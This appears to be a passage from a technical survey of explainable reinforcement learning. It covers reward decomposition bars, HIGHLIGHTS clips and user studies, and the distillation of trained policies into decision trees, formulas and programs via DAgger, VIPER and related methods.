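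Septon and colleagues tested reward bars and HIGHLIGHTS together in two online studies, one with the highway-driving agents described earlier (127 people) and one with agents playing Ms. Pac-Man (159 people). Half the participants saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and the other half saw states drawn at random from recorded play. Within each half, some saw a still image with reward bars and the others saw a short video without bars. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing video with a still image and bars, not of adding bars to video.

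For Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers changed the importance score to the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, because the game has nine actions for four directions of movement and the agents gave the redundant actions low values in every state. The researchers also used a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids showing several similar states.

For every pair of sub-rewards, such as speeding up and changing lanes, participants judged which one each agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. People who saw bars answered correctly more often in both studies (p between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving, p < 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS clips led to more correct answers than random clips in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not in driving. Among people who saw bars, choosing the states with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall.

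The researchers suggest that HIGHLIGHTS did help when an agent's preferences were close together, and give two examples. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one Ms. Pac-Man agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| States shown | Reward bars | Driving agent | Ms. Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|---|
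| HIGHLIGHTS | Yes | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Random | Yes | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | No | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Random | No | 0.18 | 0.12 |

These examples are weak evidence. For the driving agent, the margins of error for the two groups with bars overlap widely. For the Ms. Pac-Man agent, no group did better than the 0.33 expected from guessing among three answers.

### What counted as a correct answer

The agents in Septon and colleagues' studies learned with HRA's rule, in which each component assumes that the agent will pursue that component alone. An invented two-lane road shows what this does to the bars. The car earns 8 points for every step that ends in the right-hand lane and 5 points for every lane change, with a discount factor of 0.9. When the car is in the right-hand lane, HRA gives these values:

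| Action | Right-hand lane | Lane changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Change lane | 72 | 50 | 122 |

The car therefore stays in the right-hand lane at every step. It collects the 80 points for being in that lane but none of the 45 for lane changes. Changing lanes at every step would earn more, about 88 points in total.

A participant looking at the bars for staying would conclude that the agent puts the right-hand lane first. This would count as correct, because the right answers in the driving study followed from the rewards the researchers had set, and 8 is more than 5. But the same participant would also expect lane changes that never happen. The study shows that people can read an agent's priorities from the bars even when the bars predict its actions poorly.

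An ordinary pill in Ms. Pac-Man is worth only 1 point, but the maze contains so many that an agent trained on the plain rewards mostly pursues pills. Because the rewards alone don't determine what an agent prefers, the researchers judged each agent's preferences by watching its actions and Q-values over several full games. Unlike people who saw videos, people who saw bars were shown the same kind of Q-values that had helped set the answers. This overlap may explain some of the larger advantage for bars in Ms. Pac-Man.

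Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends training agents on different reward functions and asking people which one an agent was trained on, because the researchers then know the correct answer. It also notes that there is no known objective way to tell which intermediate goal an agent is pursuing at a given moment.

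### Adding a view of what happens next

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) combined bars showing what an agent expects with videos of what it then does, for three of the highway agents. Their program forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its usual policy for seven steps. In the video, a red car follows this alternative path and moves away from the real one.

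In the first study, each of 115 people saw one kind of explanation. In the second, each of 49 people saw all three kinds. Both studies asked which of two sub-rewards an agent cared about more:

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent only | 0.31 | not tested |
| Outcome videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Bars and outcome videos | 0.64 | 0.63 |

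In both studies, the combination was significantly better than either part alone. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but practice can't explain the result in the first study. The sample question in the paper offers only two answers. If every question did, guessing would score 0.50, and only the combination scored higher than that.

One possible reason for the improvement is that the videos show the policy the agent actually follows, so they can correct a misleading bar. These agents also had HRA-style networks. The combination was much smaller than the one in the strategy game, with one chart and one video per state rather than up to 24 bars and their saliency maps.

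People didn't like the combination, though. In the second study, 53 per cent ranked it last and 57 per cent ranked the videos first. In the first study, the people who saw only clips of the agent gave the highest average satisfaction rating and the fewest correct answers, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In Septon and colleagues' driving study, ratings were the same with and without bars. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) found that showing people altered game images in which the agent would act differently helped them understand agents but left them dissatisfied.

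### Sentences instead of bars

A program can also turn separate reward estimates into a sentence. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) train an extra model for each source of reward while the agent learns. This leaves the agent unchanged, so it doesn't have to be built around a split reward. When a user asks why the agent didn't take another route, the program simulates both routes and compares the models' average outputs along them. The answer might be that going down leads past dangerous blue obstacles and that going up "feels safer".

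Each extra model learns in the same way as an HRA component but treats penalties as positive numbers. The danger model therefore estimates how much danger an agent could reach if it sought danger out. This works as a measure of how close the danger is, though it is a poor forecast for an agent that avoids danger. To test faithfulness, the researchers subtracted the danger estimates from the goal estimates and found that the action with the highest result matched the agent's own in 72 per cent of cases. Agreement rose to 83 per cent where at least one estimate was strong, which covered at least a fifth of the environment.

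The main user study had 81 participants, who predicted whether an agent would go up or down around a wall to reach its goal. Some coloured shapes on the way were dangerous, but nobody told the participants which. The researchers made sure that everyone's first guess was wrong, then counted how many people got both of the next two right:

| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Sentence about the sources of reward | 85.7% |
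| Average Q-values of the two routes | 66.7% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference between the sentence and no explanation was statistically significant, and each group had only about 20 people. The sentence also named the dangerous colour, which was what participants needed to know. The result supports naming the source of a reward, but it doesn't show that splitting the Q-value helps when the names are less informative.

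### Tests of reward forecasts since 2025

A more recent experiment left out the names. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving, while the last lost points for every step it stayed alive. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of one decision. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

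| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating for understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The reward forecast came from temporal reward decomposition, which splits the Q-value by time instead of by type. It did well only for the agent that was trying to die, whose goal people identified 50.5 per cent of the time because it was the only agent with negative rewards. For the other three goals, the average was about 30 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. To tell these goals apart, people had to work out from the size and timing of the rewards whether they came from dots, ghosts or survival. The result shows that most people can infer little from unnamed rewards, but it doesn't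 count against named sub-rewards, because bars labelled "dots" and "ghosts" would have made the question trivial.

People also misjudged how much they had understood. They gave the sentence about the next action almost the same rating for understanding as the video, though the sentence led to far fewer correct answers. When people were "very confident" after reading that sentence, they were right only 20.8 per cent of the time. Towers and colleagues conclude that ratings shouldn't be used to judge whether an explanation works. They also note that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, so clearer instructions might have raised the scores.

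People who design rewards can also find them hard to interpret. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked practitioners to choose reward functions that would lead to better policies. When they saw only the reward functions, 55 per cent chose no better than at random. Most did better with a score showing how well each function matched a person's ranking of behaviours. Many of these practitioners therefore could not predict what an agent would learn from the names and numbers of the reward terms alone.

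*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that lets people choose which behaviour to look at. A user picks conditions from menus, such as a car starting in lane 1 and ending in lane 4, and the program finds matching clips. The researchers tested it with 13 graduate students and a driving agent that behaved normally until a certain event made it try to hit other cars. Eight students used the menus to look for that event, while five watched up to 40 clips ranked by HIGHLIGHTS. The students who used the menus did better, which suggests that the most important states by Q-value aren't always the ones a person needs to see to find a fault. But the groups were very small, and neither saw reward bars.

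## Fitting a decision tree to a trained policy

The students who used menus to find a driving agent's fault had to choose which conditions to search for. A decision tree fitted to the policy shows the conditions for every action at once. Fitting one is hard because a tree that acts on its own predictions soon reaches states the original policy never visited.

### Recording the policy and growing the tree

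Behaviour cloning means recording a policy's play and fitting a tree to it as a classification problem. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies it to a team of communicating agents. For each agent, the researchers recorded 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes, with 50 features per state. They then fitted a tree of limited depth to minimise disagreements with the recorded actions. With a depth limit of 15, each tree contained about 1,800 tests, 18 per cent of them on the distance to the nearest target.

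The usual fitting program is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which dates from 1984. It starts with all the recorded states in one group and tries every feature and threshold as a test. It keeps the test that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed, then repeats the search inside each group until only one action remains or the tree reaches its size limit. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is:

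1 − Σₐ pₐ²

Here pₐ is the share of the group's states in which the policy took action a. Suppose the racing car swerved in four of eight recorded states and drove straight in the other four, so the impurity is 0.5. A test for an obstacle within 30 metres puts all four swerving states and one straight state in one group, with an impurity of 0.32, and the other three straight states in a second group, with an impurity of 0. The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.2. A test on speed might put three swerving and two straight states in one group, and one swerving and two straight states in the other. The weighted average would then be 0.47, so CART chooses the obstacle test.

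CART never goes back to change an earlier test, so the tree may be larger than necessary. Finding the smallest tree is an NP-complete problem (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026, *dtControl2+ε*). No known method solves such problems quickly when they are large, so most tools use a step-by-step search like CART's.

### Small errors that grow

A tree can match almost every recorded action and still fail when it controls the car. Suppose the tree picks a wrong action on one step in a thousand along the recorded route. After the first mistake the car leaves the route, and the tree, which has no examples from there, gets every remaining step wrong. It then makes an average of 4.9 mistakes in an episode of 100 steps and 18.8 in one of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. If the car could return to the route immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and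 0.2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit. Let T be the number of steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 on each, and let ε be the share of the original policy's states in which the imitator disagrees with it. The lost reward, meaning the original policy's undiscounted return minus the imitator's, is then at most:

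T²ε

In the worst case the loss really does grow with the square of T.

Recording more of the same play doesn't help much. Ross and colleagues tested this in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, with a human driver as the expert and a simple linear model as the imitator. More training laps did not reduce the number of falls per lap, because the laps were all very similar and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its play contained no examples of being stuck against one.

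### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It begins with behaviour cloning. The imitator then plays, and the original policy labels each state the imitator reaches with the action the original policy would have taken there. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones, fits a new imitator to the whole collection and repeats. At the end it keeps the imitator that does best in validation. If the car's tree drifts towards the wall, the next tree learns from examples of steering away from it.

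In the kart game, after 15 training rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., where a stage is about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the policy it trained travelled 2,980 units on average. The average rose to 3,030 when the planner chose some of the actions during data collection, a share that halved each round. Without the planner's actions, Mario was stuck in one place for much of the early play, which produced many copies of the same example.

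DAgger works well for fitting surrogates because the original policy is a program that can easily label new states. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to fit the tree on which its explanations are based. But DAgger requires running the tree while it still performs badly, usually in a simulator.

DAgger's bound on the lost reward is:

uTε + a constant

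Here ε is the lowest average rate of disagreement any allowed imitator could achieve on the states gathered over all rounds. The factor u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the original policy takes over immediately afterwards. If a car that drifts out of its lane can return within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can lose all the remaining reward, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

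Later theory has narrowed the case for DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is larger when the imitator gives the expert's action less probability. For deterministic policies that follow the same rule at every step, they showed that the imitator's shortfall in reward grows only in proportion to T, and that querying the expert brings no general improvement. Their main result assumes that the imitator can represent the expert's policy exactly.

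A tree small enough to read can rarely match the policy exactly. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error misspecification error and notes that neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) notes that access to the expert during training somewhat reduces the growth of errors in practice. A small tree will still make some mistakes, so it matters a lot which states they occur in.

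### Weighting mistakes by their cost

DAgger counts all disagreements with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the problem with an imitator that learns to drive near a cliff. If the expert chooses "straight on" once the car has gone over the edge, an imitator that drives off at once will agree with the expert on nearly every later step. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, therefore learns from the total penalty that follows an action. To measure it, AggreVaTe lets the imitator drive until a random moment, tries an action and hands control to the expert for the rest of the episode.

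Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, brought costs into tree fitting. They wanted controllers whose safety a program could check, and trees are much easier to check than networks. A policy trained by Q-learning already comes with estimates of what each action is worth, so nobody has to measure the costs by trial. Their loss for a tree π in state s is:

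V(s) − Q(s, π(s))

V(s) is the expected future reward if the original policy acts from state s onwards, and Q(s, π(s)) is the original policy's Q-value for the action the tree chooses. The loss is zero when the tree picks the same action as the original policy or a different but equally good one.

The sum of these losses over the states the tree visits is exactly the reward it loses over an episode. If the tree chooses only the first action and the trained policy chooses the rest, the expected loss is V − Q in the first state. Letting the tree choose the second action as well adds V − Q in the state it has reached, and so on until the tree plays the whole episode.

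This loss is awkward to minimise directly, so Bastani and colleagues replace it with a simpler upper limit. Each disagreement counts in proportion to a weight that depends only on the state:

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

For a greedy policy, this weight is the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick video clips. Suppose that, close to an obstacle, swerving is worth 9 to the racing car, braking 8.8 and driving straight on −1. The weight of that state is 9 − (−1) = 10. On an empty road, where the actions are worth between 8.9 and 9, it is 0.1. The state near the obstacle therefore counts a hundred times as much, but its weight is the same for every wrong action. Braking there is worth only 0.2 less than swerving, yet the weighted loss penalizes a tree that brakes by 10, as if it had driven straight on.

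Running DAgger with this weighted loss gives an algorithm called Q-DAgger. VIPER is the version for decision trees:

1. Run the latest tree for several episodes (in the first round, run the original policy instead) and label every state reached with the original policy's action.
2. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the collection, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
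4. Fit a tree to the new set with CART.
5. After the last round, compare all the trees in validation and keep the best.

CART needs no changes because the weights are applied when the states are drawn. If the collection holds 900 empty-road states with a weight of 0.1 and 100 obstacle states with a weight of 10, the obstacle states make up 10 per cent of the collection but about 92 per cent of the new training set. Most of the tests in a small tree will then help predict the policy's actions in obstacle states.

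### The two bounds compared

Bastani and colleagues prove that Q-DAgger's lost reward is, with high probability, at most:

Tε_Q + a term that grows at most logarithmically

The factor u is absent only because ε_Q already accounts for how bad mistakes are. ε_Q is the lowest average weighted loss that any allowed imitator could achieve on the gathered states, whereas DAgger's ε is an unweighted rate of disagreement.

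| Method | Main term of the bound | States in which it counts disagreements | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | T²ε | Those the original policy visits | 1 |
| DAgger | uTε | Those the imitators visit | 1 |
| Q-DAgger | Tε_Q | Those the imitators visit | V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a) |

Suppose an episode has 100 steps worth at most 1 point each, and one wrong action can forfeit everything, so that u = 100. If the best imitator disagrees with the original policy in 5 per cent of states, DAgger's main term is 100 × 100 × 0.05 = 500, which is five times the largest possible return, so the bound is useless. Q-DAgger's main term is at most 100 × 0.05 = 5 if all the disagreements fall in states with a weight of at most 1, but it is also 500 if they all fall in the critical states. Q-DAgger's bound is therefore better only if the imitator agrees with the original policy in the critical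 states.

The guarantee doesn't cover VIPER's trees. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the imitator's parameters, which roughly means that it has a single valley and small improvements lead to the lowest point. The loss of a decision tree isn't convex, and Bastani and colleagues describe their use of CART as a heuristic. DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover trees either, for the same reason. The theorem also requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of the episode length, while the main experiment used 80 rounds of ten episodes.

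Another weakness is that the values are calculated as if the original policy took over after each of the tree's choices. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert that takes a short road with a cliff on either side instead of a longer, safe one. Even if no allowed imitator can steer along the short road, the expert's values are still higher for it, so the imitator will take it and eventually fall. Such a tree is a bad controller, but as an explanation it is at least right about which road the original policy takes.

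Recent theory supports combining queries with values when the imitator is small. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that their algorithm, OVI, requires only that the imitator can represent the expert's values, not its policy, and that this assumption isn't enough for a method that learns only from recordings. In experiments with neural networks of different sizes, OVI beat behaviour cloning, DAgger and a value-based method without queries, by the most when the imitator was much smaller than the expert. This supports VIPER only indirectly, since OVI has to estimate the values for itself and none of the imitators were trees. Viano and colleagues also note that imitators based on values match the expert's return without necessarily visiting the same states. Such imitators are efficient controllers, but using them as surrogates to explain the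 expert could be misleading.

### A chain where agreement misleads

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which counting disagreements picks the wrong policy. In one version, positions run in a row from −99 to 99, and the agent starts at 0 with 300 steps. At position −98, it can step down, out of the row, to a reward of 300. Position 99 gives a reward of 299.5, and position −99 gives none. Taking an action that isn't available in a position ends the episode with no further reward.

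The original policy goes left until it reaches −98 and then steps down. Even at position 98, it turns round and walks all the way back for the extra half point. Suppose only two imitators are allowed, one that always goes left and one that always goes right:

| Imitator | Positions on its path where it agrees | Return | Average loss V − Q per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 99 of 100 | 0 | 1 |
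| Always right | 1 of 100 | 299.5 | 0.0017 |

The imitator that always goes left is wrong only at −98, where it walks past the reward. The imitator that always goes right is wrong everywhere except at the last position, but each mistake loses nothing while there is still time to turn back, and going right all the way loses only half a point. Counting disagreements, as DAgger does, therefore selects the left-going imitator, which earns nothing, while minimising the loss V − Q selects the right-going one, which earns almost everything.

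But the proof concerns the loss V − Q, and VIPER's weight doesn't solve this problem. In every position except the two ends, some unavailable action would end the episode with nothing, so V − min Q is 300. Because the weight is the same almost everywhere, resampling by it changes very little, and "always left" still has far fewer weighted disagreements. VIPER could recover only in its last step, when it chooses among its trees, and only if one of them moves right.

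Neither imitator would explain the policy well. "Always right" is the opposite of what the original policy does, while "always left" is correct at 99 positions but omits the one action that earns the reward.

### Policies without Q-values

Many training methods, including PPO, produce a policy that gives each action a probability but no Q-values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use a stand-in:

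Q(s, a) = log π*(s, a)

Here π*(s, a) is the probability that the original policy takes action a in state s. The formula comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the approach behind SAC, in which better actions get a higher probability. If V is the value of the most likely action, a state with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a weight of log(98) ≈ 4.6, while a state with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a weight of 0.29.

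For a policy trained in another way, these weights measure how strongly the policy favors one action over the others, which may differ from how much the choice matters. A policy may strongly favor one of two harmless actions, or have no clear favorite in a dangerous state that it rarely encountered in training.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses a different stand-in for a PPO policy, the gap between the two highest logits (the network's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities). The two stand-ins can give very different weights. If two actions each have a probability of 0.495 and a disastrous third has 0.01, the gap is zero and the tree is never trained on that state, whereas the log-probability rule gives the state a weight of 3.9. The researchers say their version is not a literal reproduction of VIPER. Other results reported as VIPER may also depend on which stand-in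 the researchers chose.

### How large the trees are

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The original policy was a deep Q-network that played from images and always won 21 to 0. The trees instead received a few numbers, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and the paddle. The researchers fitted trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score:

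| Score in Pong | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

At a perfect score in Pong, DAgger's tree was about ten times as large as VIPER's. Bastani and colleagues think this is because VIPER concentrates on the critical states. This is plausible because only a few moments in Pong decide whether the paddle meets the ball, but one game can't show how much smaller VIPER's trees would be on other tasks. Even with VIPER, raising the score from 20 to 21 took another 642 nodes, so much of the tree dealt with rare situations.

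Other tasks needed far fewer or far more nodes. In a version of Cart Pole where the cart has to move to the right, a tree with three nodes (one test and two actions) earned the perfect score of 200. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the actions are continuous forces, so the researchers fitted a regression tree, which has numbers in its leaves instead of named actions. This tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the original network.

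*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) shows how trees do with a tighter limit. Its researchers capped the size at 1,024 and fitted trees to stronger policies:

| Task | Tree's return | Original policy's return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Cart-pole | 488 | 500 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Lunar Lander | 233 | 149 |

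The half-cheetah tree kept 56 per cent of the original return, compared with 96 per cent for the much larger tree from 2018. Size may not fully explain the gap, because the two trees imitated different policies. On Lunar Lander, too, a tree earned a higher return than the policy it was meant to imitate.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) suggests that one reason small trees can perform poorly is that imitating a complex policy makes poor use of their limited capacity. Searching for the best small tree without reference to the complex policy would avoid this problem, but the result would not be a surrogate for that policy.

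### Distillation with advantages

VIPER needs an original policy that can answer queries while the tree is learning. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, keep the idea of weighing mistakes by their cost but work from a fixed set of recordings. Their method, EXPLAIN, uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the original policy's average choice:

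A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The recordings have to include the Q-values of all the actions, or some other estimate of the advantages. The surrogate here is a softmax regression rather than a tree. It scores each action with a weighted sum of the state's features and turns the scores into probabilities. A reader can inspect the weights.

The method adapts an earlier theorem about the difference between two policies' returns. For rewards of at most 1 per step:

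J(surrogate) − J(original) ≥ 𝔸 − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³)

J is the expected discounted return. 𝔸 is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions in the states that the original policy visits, which is negative if the surrogate chooses worse actions. D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The term containing D accounts for the surrogate reaching states that the original policy doesn't visit, which is the problem that DAgger solves with queries.

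In practice, the bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, D² is multiplied by 495,000, although no return can exceed 100. If the probabilities in a single state differ by more than about 0.014 in total, the second term alone exceeds 100 and the bound guarantees nothing. Q-DAgger's bound averages over the states the imitators visit, so a large difference in one state can't make it useless in this way.

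EXPLAIN adjusts the surrogate to raise the average advantage and reduce the squared differences in probability, and the engineer sets the balance between the two. Because this doesn't maximise the bound itself, the theorem is better understood as the reason for using both terms than as a guarantee for any particular surrogate.

Dispoto and colleagues tested the method on a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, many of which they had made equivalent. They used three, five or ten recorded episodes and repeated each experiment six times. Adding the advantage term gave a higher and steadier return than imitation alone. This task especially suits the method, because imitation alone penalises a surrogate for choosing a different but equivalent action. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and small errors matter less, imitation alone was enough.

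Their most realistic test was a financial trading agent. The surrogate learned a simple rule, which was to buy when the volume of the best current offers to buy is larger than that of the best offers to sell, and to sell short when it is smaller. The researchers call the surrogate's profit satisfactory compared with the original agent's, although the rule is profitable only without transaction costs. A trader could understand and check this rule, but it may not be what the original agent does. The original agent's importance scores showed that most of the market features affected its decisions. The researchers report the surrogate's profit but not how often it chose the same action as the original agent.

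### Checking the tree against a known model

If engineers have an exact model of the environment, they can test every tree directly and don't need a convex loss. Kinská and colleagues' tool, dtControl2+ε, calculates an optimal policy from a finite-state model rather than training one with reinforcement learning. It then looks for a small tree whose expected result from the starting state is within a chosen margin ε of the optimum.

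The tool first removes states that the policy never reaches or where the choice of action makes no difference. One of its settings weights the remaining states by the gap between the best and worst actions, much as VIPER does, but applies the weights in the impurity calculation instead of drawing a new training set. The tool then tries to prune the tree further. A model checker calculates the exact result of following the tree's policy. If the result isn't good enough, the tool tries again, simplifying less.

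Kinská and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a hillside grid that has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. On each move, the robot has a 10 per cent chance of sliding south. An exact tree for the optimal policy had 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduced it to 21 without any loss, and allowing the chance of success to fall by up to 0.001 reduced it to five. The smallest tree sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the far side and then down. When the allowed loss was 0.01, nearly half of the 38 test problems needed only a single-node tree.

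The guarantee covers only the result, so the tree's actions can differ from the optimal policy's. The robot's five-node tree moves up in some places where the optimal policy would move right, which adds a small risk of sliding into an obstacle. The two policies succeed almost equally often, but a reader who took the tree for a description of the optimal policy would be wrong about the route.

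## The form and size of the surrogate, and who can read it

Each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one feature with one threshold, and a tree for a simulated robot can need thousands of nodes. Other surrogates use tests that combine several features, formulas instead of fixed actions, or short programs. These surrogates can be much smaller, but each part is harder to read.

### Diagonal boundaries

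In an invented version of Pong, the ball and the paddle can each be at one of four heights. The policy moves the paddle up if the ball is higher, and otherwise leaves it where it is:

| Ball height | Paddle at 1 | Paddle at 2 | Paddle at 3 | Paddle at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | up | up | up | stay |
| 3 | up | up | stay | stay |
| 2 | up | stay | stay | stay |
| 1 | stay | stay | stay | stay |

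A test on one feature can only cut this table between two rows or two columns, but the boundary between "up" and "stay" runs diagonally, so an ordinary tree has to follow it in steps. The smallest tree that gets every cell right has six tests and seven leaves. With n heights, the smallest such tree has 2(n − 1) tests, or 198 for 100 heights. If the heights can have any value, no ordinary tree is exact.

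An oblique tree can test a weighted sum of features:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ b

Here the x's are features, the w's are weights and b is the threshold. In the Pong example, one such test is enough for any number of heights. It checks whether the ball's height minus the paddle's height is greater than zero.

Oblique tests are harder to find because their weights can take any value, and harder to read because applying them requires arithmetic. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) present INTERPRETER, which reduces both problems by allowing only differences between two features. It calculates these differences beforehand and gives them to CART as extra features. But Seaquest's 172 features form 14,706 pairs, and the fitting program ran out of memory. INTERPRETER therefore removes features that never change,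 which leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs.

On Atari games, ordinary trees never came close to the original policies' scores, even with many nodes. Trees of 64 nodes that used differences matched or beat the original policy in six of eight games, but none matched it in Tennis. On simulated robots, the method matched the original policies for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper.

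In Pong, the difference between two heights is a distance, which is easy to picture, but other differences are harder to interpret. Another tree was fitted to a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. Its actions matched the expert's exactly. But each of its five tests subtracts some other quantity from a nitrogen measurement, and the first subtracts the number of days since planting. That difference has no physical meaning, and a reader could not recover the three dates from the tree. An agricultural expert did confirm that the features the tree used made sense.

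### Formulas in the leaves

An ordinary regression tree gives a fixed number at each leaf, so when the actions are continuous forces, it needs another leaf for every slight change in force. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a linear formula in each leaf and combines this with oblique tests.

ORCAID runs the original policy and groups the visited states into clusters. It then samples new states around the cluster centres, so that frequently visited states don't dominate, and records the policy's action in each new state. To split a group of states, it tries many random boundaries and fits a separate formula on each side. It keeps the boundary with the smallest error and, if the error is still too large, adjusts that boundary further. It drops features that barely affect a formula. It then merges neighbouring regions when one formula fits both almost as well as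 two did, and simplifies the conditions that define the regions. It repeats the process with new states, as DAgger does.

For Mountain Car, the result is two rules:

If c₀, c₂ or c₃ holds: acceleration = 0.8x + 0.4

Otherwise: acceleration = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9

Here x is the car's position, v is its velocity, and each c is a linear test on one or both of them. These rules performed as well as the original policy. ORCAID scales x and v to lie between 0 and 1, so the top formula always gives a positive acceleration and the bottom formula a negative one. A reader can see that the tests determine which way the car accelerates and the formulas determine how hard, but still has to work through the three tests to predict when that direction will change.

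Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and two other rule-learning programs on nine control tasks. ORCAID generally kept at least as much of the original policy's return as the others, with smaller models. Ordinary trees sometimes kept less than 75 per cent. But the size comparison may favour ORCAID, because the researchers counted the conditions in an ordinary tree as the number of features times the number of leaves, although each test in such a tree uses only one feature. ORCAID is also slower to fit, taking about 30 minutes for half-cheetah, compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary tree.

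To judge readability, the researchers asked six language models to score the surrogates from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. For Mountain Car, ORCAID averaged 4.3 and the ordinary tree 2.1. All six models preferred ORCAID to the tree in seven of the nine tasks, and they split evenly in the other two. The researchers have not yet checked whether people would agree.

Linear formulas suit forces, because a force of 2 lies between 1 and 3, but not actions whose numbers are only labels. In Lunar Lander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine, so a formula whose output falls midway between left and right fires the main engine. *ReShap* fitted one linear formula to the action numbers of a PPO policy for this task. The lander crashed, and its return was −258 per cent of the original policy's. A logistic regression, which has a separate formula for each action,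 achieved 99 per cent of the original return.

### Programs

Any tree can be written as a program of "if" and "else" statements, and INTERPRETER prints its trees as Python code so that people can edit them. Programs can also do things that trees can't, such as adding up recent sensor readings. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduced PIRL, a method that searches for programs of this kind.

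A person first writes a sketch that specifies which kinds of expression the program may contain. The search starts from a program that behaves roughly like a trained network. It then tries similar programs and keeps the one whose outputs are closest to the network's. After each round, it expands its set of examples with the states that the new program reached, as DAgger does. It stops when the reward no longer improves.

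The main test was a car-racing simulator. The sketch allowed conditions and PID controllers, which are standard in engineering and calculate an action from how far a measurement is from its target, the sum of its recent distances from the target, and how fast it is changing. One program for the accelerator had two branches that differed only in the target engine speed, which was 0.44 if the car was almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The program used two of the 29 available sensors.

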